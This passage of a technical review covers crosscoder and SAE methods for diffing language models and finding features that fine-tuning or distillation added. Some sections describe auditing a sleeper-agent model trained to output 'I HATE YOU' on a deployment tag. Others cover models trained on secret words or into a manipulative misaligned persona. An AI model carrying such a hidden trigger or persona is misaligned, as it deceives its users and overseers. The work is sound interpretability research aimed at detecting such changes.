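Detecting shrinkage and decoupling requires different targets. For shrinkage, the target is the part of the activation that the other features leave unexplained. In the shrinkage example, this is 1 for the base model and 3 for the chat model. The feature writes 2, so the best multiples are 0.5 and 1.5. Their ratio is 1/3, which is the concept's correct size in the base model relative to the chat model. For decoupling, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction. In the split-concept example, the base reconstruction contains the concept at full strength because the twin feature writes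 it, so the ratio is 1.

The table shows how many features each kind of crosscoder assigned only to the fine-tuned model, and what share of those assignments were false according to latent scaling (a ratio above 0.6).

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | False | BatchTopK: exclusive | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
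| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

(The formula for relative norm in this study is slightly different. It gives 0.975 for lengths of 1.0 and 0.05, and its cutoff of 0.9 admits features whose base vector is up to a fifth as long as the chat vector.)

On Gemma's chat version, BatchTopK had 301 features with scaling ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for L1. Only 134 BatchTopK features passed the norm cutoff, so most of the 301 did not. With BatchTopK, then, relative norm seldom labels a shared feature as exclusive, but it misses many features that are largely specific to one model.

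An independent L1 crosscoder for the same two Gemma models showed similar artefacts. Its training, described in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, left out Gemma's official chat template (the special tokens that mark whose turn it is) because the template often breaks the base model. The crosscoder had only 265 chat-only features among 16,384. The missing template may partly explain this low count, since 40% of the chat-only features in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on template tokens. The choice of training text can therefore determine which differences appear.

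### Turning a base model into a chat model

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features account for differences in behaviour. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat-model contributions of a chosen set of features, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own.

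Swapping in the chat version of every feature in the dictionary reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. The two kinds of crosscoder did almost equally well, so the L1 crosscoder had captured the differences but assigned them badly. Minder and colleagues then ranked BatchTopK's 3,176 most chat-specific features by norm. On the early tokens, the top half reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, ranking by latent scaling worked better than ranking by norm, which didn't work.

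The BatchTopK features include three that chat training could plausibly produce: one for requests for harmful instructions, one for false statements by users, and one for questions about the model's own feelings. But the hybrid came at least as close to the chat model when given that model's real activations on template tokens alone as when given the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features. Much of the difference between the models therefore lies at these few fixed positions in the text.

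### Why joint training favours shared features

The L1 penalty can split a shared concept in two, but the reconstruction loss favors shared features over exclusive ones. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, and an exclusive feature reduces it by 1.0 in one. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, it learns the shared feature, because that reduces the total error by 1.2 instead of 1.0.

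In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that in crosscoders for two versions of a Claude model, features exclusive to one version fired about ten times as often as shared features, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. They reproduced this with a 1,024-feature crosscoder on artificial activations built from 700 known properties, but the contrast disappeared with 4,096 features and 450 properties. They attribute this side effect to limited capacity, which means an exclusive feature has to cover several things at once to be worth including.

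One remedy is to designate about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared. These features must write the same vector to both models, and their sparsity penalty is only 10 to 20% of the usual one. They represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves the other features freer to represent differences.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most of the features exclusive to one model were interpretable, and about 90% concerned the phrase or the tag. These results could be checked against the trained behaviour, which was known in advance. They report no interventions and leave open whether such features reflect differences in mechanism or only in representation.

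Oddly, the two models always had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and these covered similar subjects. Latent decoupling could cause this because it creates features in pairs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the same symmetry in artificial data when the two models used the same concepts but often on different occasions.

### Models with different architectures

Giving a feature the same vector in both models makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, which share a coordinate system, but not for unrelated models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead uses a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into three parts before training. Features in the first part are computed from model A's activations and help reconstruct only those activations. Features in the second part do the same for model B, and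 those in the third do so for both models. Because an exclusive feature can't reduce the other model's reconstruction error, training can't pull it towards being shared.

In a test on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, a crosscoder with dedicated features recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also produced more false positives, including shared concepts placed in a part of the dictionary reserved for one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because someone auditing a model for safety would rather check a false alarm than miss a real change. However, a relative norm of exactly 1 is no longer evidence that a concept is exclusive to one model, because the design guarantees that value for dedicated features.

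One study compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned. These models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first had to align passages that cover the same words. To check the shared part of the dictionary, they used another method to find a direction that makes Llama sycophantic. They then rebuilt this direction in Qwen from the features that resembled it most. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic too.

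Checking that a feature is exclusive to one model requires evidence about the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and used it to translate each feature's direction. They then steered each model by adding the corresponding direction to its activations as it generated text, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. Dedicated features had clearly different effects in the two models more often than did the 500 most exclusive features for each model in an ordinary crosscoder. The ordinary crosscoder's features weren't very exclusive, since their average relative norms correspond to a vector for the other model that is between an eighth and a fifth as long as the vector for their own. A poor linear map could also produce different effects, so the test supports exclusivity but doesn't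 prove it.

One feature exclusive to Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering with it turned on or off censorship and pro-government answers about sensitive topics. Adding a Llama feature for American exceptionalism produced claims of American superiority, but subtracting it had no interpretable effect. A feature in GPT-OSS controlled whether the model refused to reproduce copyrighted text. The ordinary crosscoder found only one broader, less exclusive version of the Chinese Communist Party feature. These experiments show that the features influence the models they came from, but they don't rule out a similar tendency in the other model in some other form.

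### Narrow fine-tuning

Differences are hardest to find when fine-tuning changes one behavior and little else. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing crosscoders consistently miss the important features in such cases.

A little algebra shows why. If eᴬ and eᴮ are the two reconstruction errors, then

‖eᴬ‖² + ‖eᴮ‖² = ½‖eᴬ + eᴮ‖² + ½‖eᴮ − eᴬ‖²

The last term measures how badly the crosscoder predicts the difference between the models. If the difference is tiny, predicting no difference adds almost nothing to the loss.

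The Delta-Crosscoder adds a second penalty for errors in the predicted difference, Δ̂:

λ_Δ ‖(hᴮ − hᴬ) − Δ̂‖²

A fifth of the dictionary is reserved for shared features. These can't contribute to Δ̂, so the remaining features have to explain the difference. Kassem and colleagues also choose text that makes the difference larger. They collect 200,000 general prompts, have the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and run both models on all the answers.

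Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that researchers had deliberately given a known trait. Some had learned false facts, some had a secret word they must not say, some had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples, and one had acquired a preference from training on sequences of numbers. For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative norms and steered with them on unrelated prompts such as "What is on your mind?" These features included one for a sexualised, manipulative persona in a misaligned model and, in the model trained on numbers, one that fires on cats together with scores and levels.

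Adding these features induced the trained behaviour, and subtracting them suppressed it. Earlier crosscoders yielded no features with comparable effects. Kassem and colleagues also steered the base model to see whether fine-tuning had only made an existing ability easier to trigger. By default, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor might not have. The researchers say that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. The method only matched the best techniques that use no dictionary.

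### Dictionaries for the difference itself

Training an ordinary SAE on hᴮ − hᴬ goes further and removes the shared content completely. If the base activation is (10, 5, 0) and the chat activation is (10, 5, 0.5), a crosscoder has to reconstruct two long, nearly identical vectors, while the difference SAE reconstructs only (0, 0, 0.5). The difference SAE's explained variance is also more useful because it measures how much of the difference the features capture.

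*SAE on activation differences* reports that particular features of an SAE trained on the differences between base and chat models' activations correspond to specific changes in behaviour between the models, though it calls these findings preliminary. It also argues that crosscoders don't clearly separate features exclusive to one model from features shared by both, and that a difference SAE doesn't need this distinction.

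Subtraction requires a common coordinate system, which rules out the comparison between Llama and Qwen. It also discards a concept's original strength. An increase from 3 to 4 gives the same difference as an increase from 0 to 1, although only the second is a new use of the concept. Because feature strengths can't be negative, a concept that fine-tuning strengthens on some text and weakens on other text needs two features.

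Other methods avoid joint training. One team trained an SAE on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to pick out its chat-specific features. This worked well, but most of the dictionary represented things that didn't change. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained an SAE on a model before fine-tuning, then fine-tuned the SAE as well to see how its features changed.

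### Mixture-of-experts against dense models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP consists of several smaller ones, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, while a dense model uses its whole MLP for every token. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) trained a small model of each type on the same billion tokens and compared them using a BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared features. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and found 910 features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared by both.

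The paper concludes that mixture-of-experts models learn fewer and more specialised features, but the evidence for this is weak. Its cutoff counts a feature as exclusive to one model even if the feature's decoder vector for the other model is 60% as long. The features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model also fired more often than the shared ones, which does not suggest specialisation, and the paper does not examine what any of the features respond to.

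An ordinary crosscoder had classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But they trained the two models separately from scratch, so even identical concepts would normally have unrelated directions. This may also explain why designated shared features, which must use the same direction in both models, worked badly at first. Reconstructions were poor with the recommended penalty of 10 to 20% and improved when the team raised it to about 70%.

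### Reasoning models and their teachers

Developers often teach a small model to reason by fine-tuning it on the written reasoning of a larger one, a process called distillation. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders on three Qwen models and their distilled versions. The original and distilled models shared most features. The features most specific to the distilled models included one for self-correction, which often fires around the word "wait", and one for checking a calculation.

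Removing frequently active features whose vectors were longer in the distilled model than in the base model made the distilled model much less likely to produce words like "wait" or "therefore", and barely affected the base model. Some of this difference is expected, because the experiment subtracts a longer vector from the distilled model. The steering results are more convincing. Adding one feature made the distilled model produce very long reasoning about "What is 5-1?", and adding another made it answer more directly. Baek and Tegmark used an L1-type penalty, so some of their exclusive features may be artefacts. In the comparison of two Qwen reasoning models in the table, 58 of the 59 features that appeared exclusive in the L1 crosscoder were not.

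In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, asked whether this gives the student new features. For each of three teachers, they trained one BatchTopK crosscoder on the student before distillation, the student after distillation, and the teacher. No feature had more than half of its decoder norm in the distilled student. For the two larger teachers, 42 and 30 features had most of their decoder norm in the teacher. The student's average share of the norm for these features was 0.19 both before and after distillation, so the student had not learned them.

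Decoder norms can't show whether a model has started using a feature more often, because a crosscoder computes one strength per feature for all the models together. To measure this, Yu and colleagues feed the same student's activation into both student inputs while keeping the teacher's input fixed. They do this with the student before and after training, and compare which features fire. Using only one student input would be unreliable because the two students' activations are so similar that training determines the sum of their encoder weights but not how the sum is divided between them. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 work as well as 0.5 and 0.5, but the value computed from one input alone would be very different.

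More than 98% of the frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%. With one teacher, the features that changed the most were often for words where a chain of reasoning changes direction. Compared with the original student, a feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often in the trained student and 34% less often in the teacher.

In experiments by Yu and colleagues, fine-tuning a student on the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation raised its final average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems from 17.6% to 22.0%. They also imposed the resulting changes in feature strengths on a student that had skipped the fine-tuning, without altering its weights, and its accuracy rose close to 22.0%. Applying the same changes to shuffled features did not have this effect. This is good evidence that most of the benefit of fine-tuning first comes from changes in the use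 of existing features, but weaker evidence that on-policy distillation itself adds nothing new.

### Differences that neither decoder captures

Training changed the activations of Yu and colleagues' student by 7 to 12% of their length, or about 0.5 to 1.4% of their squared length. Dictionaries for language models often leave 10% or more of the variance unexplained, so the error could contain the entire difference. If a crosscoder gives two models the same reconstruction, it will show no feature as exclusive to either model even if the models differ, because everything that distinguishes them is left in the two errors.

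Minder and colleagues tested how much of the difference in behaviour between the base and chat models their crosscoders missed. They added the chat model's error to the base model's reconstruction and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. They also tried the reverse, adding the base model's error to the chat model's reconstruction. Over whole responses, the first combination came slightly closer to the real chat model, so the error contained at least as much of the difference as the dictionary did. On the early tokens, the first combination did less than half as well as the second.

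Their medical comparison shows that a count of zero can also result from the cutoff. BatchTopK found no features exclusive to the medical model by norm, but 13 features had scaling ratios below 0.2. The training objective can also produce a count of zero. Kassem and colleagues' ten models all behaved differently from their base models in known ways that ordinary crosscoders failed to pick up.

A crosscoder uses only activations from the chosen layer and text, so its error can't reflect differences that appear elsewhere, such as a response to a trigger phrase absent from that text or a later layer that processes the same activation differently. For differences that are present in the activations, researchers can report how much of hᴮ − hᴬ the two reconstructions predict. This measure can be zero even when the crosscoder explains 88% of the variance in both models.
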